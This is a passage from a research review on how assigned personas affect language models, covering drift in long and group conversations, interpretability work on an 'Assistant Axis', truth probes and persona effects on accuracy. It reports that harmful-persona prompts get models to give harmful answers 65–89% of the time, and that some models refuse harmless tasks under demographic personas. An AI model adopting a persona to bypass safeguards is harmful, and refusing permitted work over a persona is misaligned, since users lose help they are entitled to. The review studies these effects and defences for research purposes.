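*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer memory system designed to prevent this second kind of error. Its agents play characters from novels. The system labels each fact in a book with the characters who could know it, and an agent can retrieve only facts labeled with its character's name. On 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels, the agents correctly answered 68.1% of the questions their characters could answer and declined 81.2% of those they couldn't. With ordinary retrieval from the whole book, they correctly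 answered 63.8% and declined 10.0%.

The comparison favors the new system because the same labels filter its memories and determine which questions it should decline. The 10% is more interesting, since it shows that telling a model to play someone who doesn't know a fact usually fails when that fact is in its context.

Park and colleagues also tracked how two pieces of news spread through Smallville. At the start, only Sam knew about his candidacy and only Isabella knew about her party. Two days later, eight of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy and thirteen knew about the party. The researchers confirmed that the agents had learned the news from others by finding the conversations in their memories. Of the twelve agents who heard about the party from others, five came. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments that kept them from going, and four said they were interested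 but had made no plan to go.

This is good evidence that information can pass through a community of agents without a script. But the researchers counted who had heard the news, not who believed it, and Smallville had no rival groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent discounts information from an out-group.

The most troubling result for anyone who wants stable identities was that Isabella's interests seemed to change after she talked with her guests. Other villagers suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to the party, and she rarely refused, though neither idea suited her character. She later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Klaus, who was supposed to care about gentrification, said he drew inspiration from local politics, "medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature".

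Park and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's training had made the agents too agreeable. Their design probably made the agents even more agreeable, because each polite conversation became a memory that could then enter the self-description. An agent that begins as a loyal Blue and spends its days chatting with Greens could lose its loyalty in the same way, without hearing a good argument for giving it up.

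### Simulating a thousand real people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 real American adults. Unlike Smallville's invented residents, these simulations could be checked against the people they represented. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments.

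The revised study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The program puts a person's entire interview into the prompt, leaving out the survey questions it is about to ask, and tells the model to answer as that person. The study therefore tests how well a model can take on an identity, but not how long it can keep one.

Accuracy here means the share of survey questions on which the simulation chose the same answer as the person. A perfect score would be an unreasonable target, because participants gave the same answers only 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. Dividing a simulation's accuracy by this figure gives a relative score. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still cites the study's original headline result, a relative score of 85%, which means the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves. The revised results can also be converted to relative scores.

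| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Relative to the participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A relative score of 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. The interviews clearly help, but most of what they add seems to be factual information, since replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only to 68.7%.

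The results for short descriptions matter more for persona experiments, which often supply little else. A paragraph or a list of demographic details did hardly better than ignoring the individual. Simulations given demographic details mostly produced the answers the model would have given anyway. They agreed with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the actual person only 61% of the time. Simulations given interview and survey data agreed with the no-information simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

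When a short description changed the answers, it tended to produce a caricature. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants but 0.57 among their demographic simulations. These simulations also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments by a median factor of 8.2. One experiment had no detectable effect on people but a significant effect on the demographic simulations. Giving the simulations interviews and survey answers reduced the correlation to 0.38 and the factor to 4.9. A model given a one-line partisan persona may therefore behave in a more partisan way than the people it is meant to represent.

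Richer identities didn't improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The simulations' choices were closer than the participants' to those that earn the most money. So even a model that captures a person's attitudes quite well may not act as that person would when something is at stake.

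### Losing a persona in discussion

Isabella took up other people's interests but never claimed to be someone else. Agents in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) occasionally did. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities, put them in groups of five and asked them survey questions about international affairs, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine. Each agent answered privately before and after a group discussion. The researchers excluded agents whose first answers didn't fit the views of their assigned country.

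In debates where one agent disagreed with the other four, the dissenter changed its private answer 46% of the time, and 88% of those changes were to the group's final answer. This resembles the result of Asch's conformity experiment, with two differences. First, agents changed their answers 15% of the time even when all five had initially agreed, so some of the dissenters' changes reflect instability rather than conformity. Second, having another dissenter made little difference. When two agents faced a majority of three, the dissenters still changed their answers 44% of the time, whereas one truthful partner cut the errors of Asch's participants to a quarter.

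Baltaji and colleagues suggest that each opinion in the chat influences the model roughly in proportion to how often it appears, because the other speakers' messages are just more text in the model's prompt. If so, "peer pressure" is a misleading name for what happened, because a person who gives in to a group knows which opinion was their own, while the model may just be giving the most prominent answer in its context.

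Open changes of identity were rare. In collaborative discussions, agents announced the wrong nationality in about one message in 200. In the debate about Ukraine, the Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent". These errors usually happened just after someone had mentioned the other nationality. The researchers found them by searching for such phrases, so they would have missed an agent that took on another country's point of view without saying so.

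The effect of telling agents to debate and stand firm is less clear. The abstract reports that such instructions made agents less constant, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) repeats this. But in the original paper's detailed results, the instructions made agents more constant on two measures. Agents announced a wrong nationality less often in debates, although the paper gives the rate as both 0.018% and one in 2,000 (0.05%). They also ended less often with an opinion that nobody had expressed before (1.1% of cases after debates, 1.64% after collaboration).

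### Long conversations

A persona can also fade outside a group. *Attractor States* describes a 2024 study by Li and others in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and others proposed that the system prompt has less influence on the next reply as a conversation grows because it becomes a smaller part of the context.

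Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer test in *Persistent Personas?*, in which seven models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds. They cut the dialogues at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut to measure the effect of conversation length. As the conversations went on, the models stayed in character less, and their personality scores moved toward those of the same models without a persona. In-character speech declined faster when users wanted practical help, such as a recipe, than when they asked the character about itself. All the dialogues fitted within the models' context windows, so the character description was still in the prompt when the model stopped following it.

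The side effects of a persona also faded. At first, models with personas were worse at following instructions than models without them, and more willing to answer harmful requests. Over long dialogues, the safety gap narrowed, as did the gap in general instruction-following when the conversation was about the character. Experiments that assign a persona and examine a single reply may therefore measure its effect at its strongest. An agent a hundred steps into a task may be reasoning much as it would without a persona.

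An agent's description of itself can stay the same while its behavior drifts from its persona. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to portray adults with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms during 18-turn conversations with a neutral listener. The models completed a symptom questionnaire about themselves at turns 6, 12 and 18, and other models rated the transcripts. On a scale from 0 to 36, average self-ratings changed by no more than 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18. Ratings by the other models fell by 3.5 points for high-symptom personas and 2.4 for moderate ones. For high-symptom personas, the drop ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT-5.1.

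In a companion experiment, models without a persona rated themselves at 14.7 on average, while observers who read the models' accounts of a working day rated them at 2.2. The questionnaires seem to measure a model's self-description, which can differ greatly from its behavior.

A persona may also contradict itself without fading. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a method borrowed from police interrogation. A program asked ten questions about a person's life, then forty more that followed from earlier answers. It checked factual claims on the web and finally repeated the first ten questions. A simulated patient who denies having allergies and later describes a severe reaction to penicillin would fail this test. None of the eight groups of persona agents matched the 63 human volunteers on the combined score.

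The comparison is a little unfair, because people can draw on their actual lives, while an agent has to invent whatever its description leaves out and then stay consistent with what it invented. But the same is true of nearly every persona in an experiment, and the model makes up more of the character as the conversation goes on.

Training a model on a persona doesn't reliably keep the persona consistent. The two lowest-scoring groups in *PICon* were both models that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, for role-play or consistency. *Point of Order* (2025), by contrast, found that fine-tuning made speakers in simulated civic meetings more stable. It measured how accurately one could identify the speaker from a turn, and fine-tuning reduced the average change in that accuracy between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning preserves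 a character's voice better than the facts of its life.

*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier work that personas reliably decay toward an average identity as the context grows, but "reliably" is too strong, at least for the Assistant. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions in which people had worked with coding agents. They copied each session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A model would typically reply that it has no preferences after filler, but might say Python after a real session.

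In one representative session, 17 of 23 models moved away from the usual Assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But across all 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards. Transcripts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the agent's own history wasn't the cause. The size of the change depended on which model did the scoring, and when Ding and colleagues averaged the scores of two judges, the change was indistinguishable from zero.

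Even at its largest, the change was mostly in manner. When asked directly what it was, the model answered much as the normal Assistant would, and a liking for Python does not amount to a new identity. Coding itself may help keep the model stable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which measured networks' internal activity, also found that coding conversations were generally stable and that drift was most common in conversations about philosophy and therapy.

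## Whether a persona replaces the default assistant inside the network

When a model answers as a pharmacist or a pirate, its replies alone don't show whether a new character has replaced the Assistant or the Assistant is imitating that character. Researchers have therefore examined the network's activations during role-play.

A network turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to these numbers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. The network computes the probabilities for the next token from the final list.

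A list of two numbers can mark a point on a map, and a list of five thousand can mark a point in a five-thousand-dimensional space. Some directions in that space have a recognisable meaning. Suppose the activations average (4, 1) over polite replies and (2, 1) over rude ones. The difference is (2, 0), so politeness lies along the first coordinate. Researchers can then measure how far a new reply's activations lie along this direction (their projection). They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it writes. If this makes the replies more polite, the direction affects politeness as well as correlating with it.

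### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues mapped how three models with public weights represent 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per character, which gave 1,200 replies per character. Another model judged whether each reply was in character. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over the replies that were, keeping full portrayals separate from those in which the model still called itself an AI. This gave 377 to 463 averages per model, up to two for each character.

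They next used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. In all three models, the leading direction ran from figures such as ghosts and bards to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. When the researchers added the default Assistant to the map, it fell within 3% of one end of this direction, but far from the ends of the next nine. They hadn't used the Assistant to compute the directions, so the method didn't force this result. Inside these networks, personas seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

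The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over fully portrayed characters. It closely resembles the leading direction, and much of it seems to exist before chat training. When the researchers steered pre-trained models toward the Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often with a religious purpose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy early in pre-training, and these directions still steered the finished chat models. Both results fit the persona selection model's claim that chat training builds on characters the network already has.

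A short role description often does not replace the default Assistant persona. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose regardless of the role they were given.

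To study drift in conversations about therapy and philosophy, the researchers had other models play users for up to 15 turns. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous one. The model seems to respond largely to what the user has just written, so "drift" may be a misleading word, though users' messages also escalate as a conversation goes on.

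When a prompt cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, its activations started far from the Assistant end, but they also returned to the normal range once the user had asked for enough ordinary explanations. Qwen had answered the earlier unethical requests, but after this return it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated trials.

#### Limiting movement along the axis

Prompts that assign a harmful persona got these models to give harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Lu and colleagues reduced this with activation capping, which sets a minimum projection on the axis:

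h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Applied to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. (Anthropic's summary of the study gives roughly 50%.)

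This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour, but not that it captures everything about a persona. With capping, Qwen still took the role of the insider-trading broker, but it steered the user toward legal alternatives or refused. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant much better than it identifies which character the model has moved toward.

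*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found a similar gap between behaviour and activations, using a direction for emotional responsiveness. Telling models to be cynical lowered their responsiveness scores by as much as 0.74 points, but no persona moved their activations along that direction by more than 0.055. Steering along the direction moved scores and activations together in two of the models. A persona can evidently change behaviour through activation changes that the chosen direction doesn't capture, so a small movement along one direction is weak evidence that little has changed.

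The Assistant's direction also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, where 1 means the same direction. Two separate extractions in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so noise doesn't account for most of the difference. The picture of a single Assistant that a persona either displaces or leaves alone is therefore too simple.

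### What personas share with the Assistant

A projection reduces a persona to one number. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead broke activations into many parts using a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which in this study held about 65,000. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to something recognisable, such as dogs or a formal tone.

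The researchers studied Gemma-3-4B, a small model with 34 layers, in three settings. It replied as the Assistant, played one of four personas, or wrote a story about a character. The personas were Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; and Poppy, a dog. Users expressed emotions such as anger or joy, and the model wrote 50 tokens in reply.

Danilov and colleagues looked for features at layers 9, 17 and 22, on the tokens between the user's turn and the model's and on the words "you" and "I". They discarded features that were rarely active, were equally active everywhere or depended on the exact wording of the instructions. To find out what each remaining feature did, they steered the model with it. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers. The table shows how many were substantially active in both settings of each pair.

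| Settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Role-play and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Steering with 15 of the features made characters act more like the Assistant in some way, for example by offering help or comforting the user. The features for such habits were active in 82% of the Assistant's replies on average and 57% of the personas' replies, but in almost none of the stories. An early feature that makes characters describe themselves as artificial was active in at least 47% of replies for every persona, which is surprising for personas such as a janitor or a dog.

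Two other features were active in most role-play and in stories the user requested, but in fewer than 8% of the Assistant's replies. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed them, the model tended to discuss how it would portray a character instead of speaking as one. They call the state linked to these features Immersive Simulation Mode. In their account, a role-played persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds immersion and its own traits, while a story character lacks that core. The personas differ more from one another in the later layers.

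One weakness of this comparison is that Jamy and the Assistant both reply to an upset user, while a character in a story has no user to comfort. The stories also used different characters, and a fairer test would put Poppy in both role-play and stories. But replying to an upset user doesn't explain why personas activate a feature for being artificial. The main pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, where features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in 56% of role-play replies and at most 0.1% of stories. Still, four personas are very few, and none was a partisan or a member of a rival group.

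### Writing a part and predicting one

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) argue that chat training leads a network to enact the Assistant rather than merely simulate it by predicting text. A network that enacts a character treats its output as its own action, which will affect the input it receives next. If the Assistant were only one character among many, the network should treat its lines much like any other character's. The enaction argument complicates the persona selection model, which Lindsey also co-wrote.

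G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one token and 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. Chat replies may simply be easier to predict, so they also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

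The effect depends on training. The pre-trained version of Llama showed no such preference, but this is a weak comparison because it was reading the chat version's text. OLMo-3 is a better comparison because the researchers tested it on its own text at each stage of training. It showed essentially no effect after pre-training. After training on sample conversations, it had lower entropy on its own text only when that text appeared in the Assistant's turn, and further training extended the effect to other positions.

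When all five models played a pirate, each had lower entropy on its own pirate's text than on text from the other models' pirates, so something specific to the model persists when the character changes. But when the researchers varied the personas Llama used for writing and reading, entropy was lowest when both were the default Assistant, so Llama doesn't seem to process the pirate in quite the same way as the Assistant.

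It is less clear whether this amounts to self-recognition. A model writes tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text will rarely contain surprising ones. G. and Lindsey found that steering a model's internal measure of surprise downward also lowers its entropy. Low surprise could therefore explain much of the result without any sense of authorship. The prompts were also simple, and the effect may not carry over to an agent's context, where the model's own words are mixed with files, search results and messages from other agents.

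### What the model treats as true

If a persona replaced the default assistant, a model playing Darwin should believe what Darwin believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas. They wrote false claims that each persona would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. To measure whether the network represented each claim as true, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations.

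With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time. Its activations still represented the character's mistaken beliefs as false, although these beliefs scored slightly closer to true than the matched claims. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the beliefs' score by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned model defended these beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the persona would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character.

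More intensive training had a larger effect. Training a model on a written account of a character's worldview, and then on the character's descriptions of itself, moved the mistaken beliefs up by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Training that caused emergent misalignment moved false claims about historical atrocities up by 0.28. A prompt therefore doesn't usually make the model become its character, though some training comes closer to doing so.

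All this depends on the probe detecting truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, and many failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. Each of the eight also failed at least one test that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the right answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The researchers then built a probe that passed these tests and could still distinguish facts from a persona's falsehoods when both followed the persona's prompt. This supports the view that the Assistant's knowledge remains available during role-play, though a model may have such knowledge without using it.

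Something similar may be true of behavior. *ANIMASK* (2026) placed models in story worlds as characters and compared each choice with what the model would have done without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default action was one the character would accept. When it wasn't, the default was usually more cautious than the character would be. A model that seems to play a character well may therefore often be acting as it would have without the persona.

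### Following a persona to an answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced how a one-word persona affects answers to multiple-choice questions. They used about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects and 16 identities, such as "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student". Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny by current standards, and they repeated part of the work on two others of up to 3 billion parameters. Activation patching works as follows:

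1. Find a question that the model gets right as a good student and wrong as a bad student.
2. Run the "good" prompt and save the output of every component.
3. Run the "bad" prompt, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how much the score of the right answer rises, minus the average rise across all four options.

If the right answer gains 0.5 and the four options gain 0.2 on average, the effect is 0.3. A large effect means the component carries persona information that affects the answer.

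The largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1–3 and the attention heads in layers 9–11. Replacing the first MLP's output at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as replacing it at every word. The early MLPs affected the answer only through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs turn the identity word into a richer representation, which attention heads in the middle of the network then use. This differs from the older view that early layers handle mainly syntax. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also suggests a role for attention, since in two other models the direction for an evil persona turned sharply at one attention layer and stayed nearly constant afterwards.

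The evidence for the route is more convincing than the evidence that personas impair reasoning. Only the good student was right on 272 questions and only the bad student on 245, a net difference of about 0.2% of the test. Poonia and Jain argue that personas introduce bias because patching in activations from the neutral prompt, "helpful assistant", improves the answers. But they patched only questions that the neutral prompt had got right and the persona had got wrong, so patching could hardly do anything but improve the answers. On another 227 questions, "Asian student" was right and the neutral prompt was wrong. The model also had to answer with a letter immediately, without writing any reasoning.

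Finding a persona in a network's activations doesn't show that it biases the network's reasoning. A model could represent itself as a loyal member of the Blue group at every layer and still give a Green's correct answer full weight. Patching could help test for bias. Researchers could give a Blue model the same answer from a Blue and from a Green, swap the activations at the colour word, and see whether the model's confidence in the answer changes. They would also need to repeat the test without assigning the model a group, since it might give Greens' answers less weight even without a persona.

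## How an irrelevant persona affects accuracy and decisions

Since 2023, researchers have often found that giving a model a religion, a physical disability or a favourite colour changes its accuracy on tasks unrelated to the trait. But the largest changes come from old models or from tests that didn't control for the wording of the prompt.

### Refusals and wrong answers

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 19 personas, including a physically disabled person, a religious person, a woman and a lifelong Republican. They tested each persona on 24 sets of questions, most of them from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They worded the persona instruction in three ways and ran each version three times, so every score is an average of nine runs.

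The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than the able-bodied one, a relative drop that would take a score of 60% down to 40%. The religious persona scored 69% lower on college chemistry than a persona described only as "a human". The man, woman and white person personas did about as well as the human one overall. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly who was better at maths, its answer was that physical disability made no difference.

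In 58% of the disabled persona's errors, the model declined to answer, citing some supposed limit of the persona. Refusals on this scale could account for most of the drop in accuracy. For example, if the able-bodied persona got 60 out of 100 questions right and the disabled persona got 40, about 35 of the disabled persona's 60 errors would be refusals. Of the 65 questions it tried, it would have gotten 62% right, slightly more than the able-bodied persona's 60%.

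The 60 is an invented figure, and a model that declines the hardest questions will do better on the rest, so the example doesn't show that the model's reasoning was unharmed. Gupta and colleagues also found extra mistakes in answers that contained no explicit stereotype. But refusing to do a sum is a different fault from getting it wrong, because the refusal comes from a false belief about disabled people, and a developer might stop the refusals without improving the model's arithmetic.

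GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of the four models in the study. It showed a bias with 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for the main version of ChatGPT-3.5. This way of counting is lenient, because it includes any persona that did significantly worse on even one of the 24 sets, and with that many comparisons a few will look significant by chance.

### Is it the persona or the wording?

Almost any change to a prompt can alter some of a model's answers, so a fair test must compare the effect of a persona with the effect of an equally trivial change in wording. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with thirty ways of saying "helpful assistant", which should differ only in wording, across seven models.

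Scores varied more across the personas than across the thirty paraphrases, for every model and every set of questions. The largest gap was 38.56 percentage points, between the personas of an asexual person and a person with a fascist ideology, when GPT-3.5 answered questions about popular misconceptions. Comparing personas with paraphrases this way somewhat exaggerates the effect of personas, because the best and worst of 162 scores will usually be further apart than the best and worst of thirty, even by chance. But scores for the paraphrases stayed close to the score without a persona, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

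The 38.56 points are also a poor measure of what an irrelevant identity does, because a fascist presumably believes many false things, and a model that plays one faithfully should get some of these questions wrong. Averaged over three sets of questions, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 points for GPT-4.

Names and favourite colours make a cleaner test, because they imply nothing about what a character knows. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tried twelve names and six colours on nine models and 27 tasks. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. These personas had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and on whether the prompt gave a name or a colour.

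These figures are for the worst name or colour on each task, and the worst of twelve names will show a drop even if names only add noise. A regression covering all the names and colours still showed a significant drop, so the effect is real, though for a typical name it must be far smaller than 30 points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

The character account has difficulty explaining this result, because it holds that a persona should affect performance only where the character's traits bear on the task, and liking green has no apparent bearing on geometry. Sensitivity to irrelevant text explains the result better.

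### What has changed in newer models

The refusals have largely disappeared from some families of models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen demographic personas to sixteen models with public weights and counted how often the models refused harmless requests. Llama 2 13B, from 2023, refused 87% of the time when asked to judge whether a text was offensive, and 13% of the time when asked whether one sentence followed from another. Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time on the first task and never on the second.

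Llama 2 refused to judge offensiveness about 75% of the time even without a persona, so personas weren't the main cause of its refusals. Testing it only with personas would have hidden this. Among Google's Gemma models, refusals on the same task rose from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B, and nearly all of the newer model's refusals depended on the persona. Averaged over models and tasks, refusals were most common for the Black persona (14.7%) and the white persona (12.3%), which suggests that any mention of race could trigger them.

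Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effects of personas. This generally seems right for refusals, but a persona can also make some of a model's answers worse without causing it to refuse any questions.

There is little evidence on accuracy in newer models. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that the choice of demographic persona changed the accuracy of what it calls frontier models by at most 0.8 points. But those models, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Accuracy changed more in smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points with personas, while GPT-OSS 20B lost 8.5, partly because it often returned an empty answer.

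*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a related test on thirteen models, including somewhat stronger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave them an irrelevant profile of the user without changing the models' own personas, and accuracy fell by up to 4.3%. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to a model's identity may therefore come from irrelevant personal details in the context, whether or not they describe the model.

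### Expert personas

Many people tell a model that it is an expert, hoping for better answers. On questions with a right answer, the benefit is small or absent. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that expert personas did better in their own field than personas from other fields did, but no better overall than the model without a persona. *Principled Personas* reports that expert personas matched or beat the model without a persona on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Each step up in specialisation, such as from an expert in history to an expert in ancient history, added 0.8 points.

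Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, they asked Mistral-7B for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3 and answered 35/36. With a maths expert persona, it wrongly counted nine such outcomes.

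The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. The experts in *Principled Personas* matched the task, and some matched the individual question, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation. Hu and colleagues used eight broad experts, in fields such as writing and coding, which can't have matched MMLU's 57 subjects closely.

Hu and colleagues also tested models trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek's R1. Every persona raised these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, but an expert persona suited to the task helped no more than a random one. They attribute the gain to the extra text, which seems to have prompted longer reasoning.

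Expert personas change how a model writes and what it agrees to do. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small overall differences in quality, though the answers sounded more expert and were less clear. An expert persona may therefore make a model more convincing without making it right more often.

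### Agents with demographic personas

A mistake that loses one point on an exam might do more damage when an agent makes it, because each of the agent's steps builds on the last. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) gave three models 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. The agents did simulated household chores, shopped online, played a card game, ran commands on a computer and queried a database.

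On the two technical tasks, scores typically changed by 2 to 5 points. The largest changes were in the card game, including the study's headline figure, a 26.2-point drop for DeepSeek-V3 with the persona of someone from Africa. The table gives the card-game scores for race and origin.

| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
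| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

The table doesn't show a consistent stereotype, though Cao and colleagues see human stereotypes in results like these. DeepSeek did best with the white persona, while Qwen did worst with it. GPT-4o-mini did worst with the persona of someone from America.

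Seventeen of the eighteen scores with a persona are lower than the score without one, which suggests a problem with the baseline. Each persona run began with a short exchange in which the user announced the role and the assistant offered to help with any questions. The baseline had no such exchange. Some of the drop may therefore come from starting a card game with an irrelevant conversation, and a neutral opening, such as "From now on, you are a person", would have helped to separate that effect from the persona's.

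The missing control can't explain why DeepSeek scored 77.0 with one persona and 45.0 with another, since both had the same kind of opening. But without repeated runs or paraphrases of each persona, it's hard to tell the effect of identity from that of particular words. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The household scores for race and origin are all even whole percentages, as they would be if the test had fifty tasks, and a 4-point change would then be a difference of two tasks. In that test, DeepSeek's score rose with five of the six race and origin personas and did not fall with the sixth.

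### Personas in strategic games

A wrong answer on an exam is clearly a failure. It is less clear what counts as one when an agent has to choose between its own gain and a common good. Game theory offers a standard for this, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In symbols, the choices a* are an equilibrium if

uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ*)

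for every player i and every alternative aᵢ, where uᵢ is the player's payoff and a₋ᵢ* stands for everyone else's choices.

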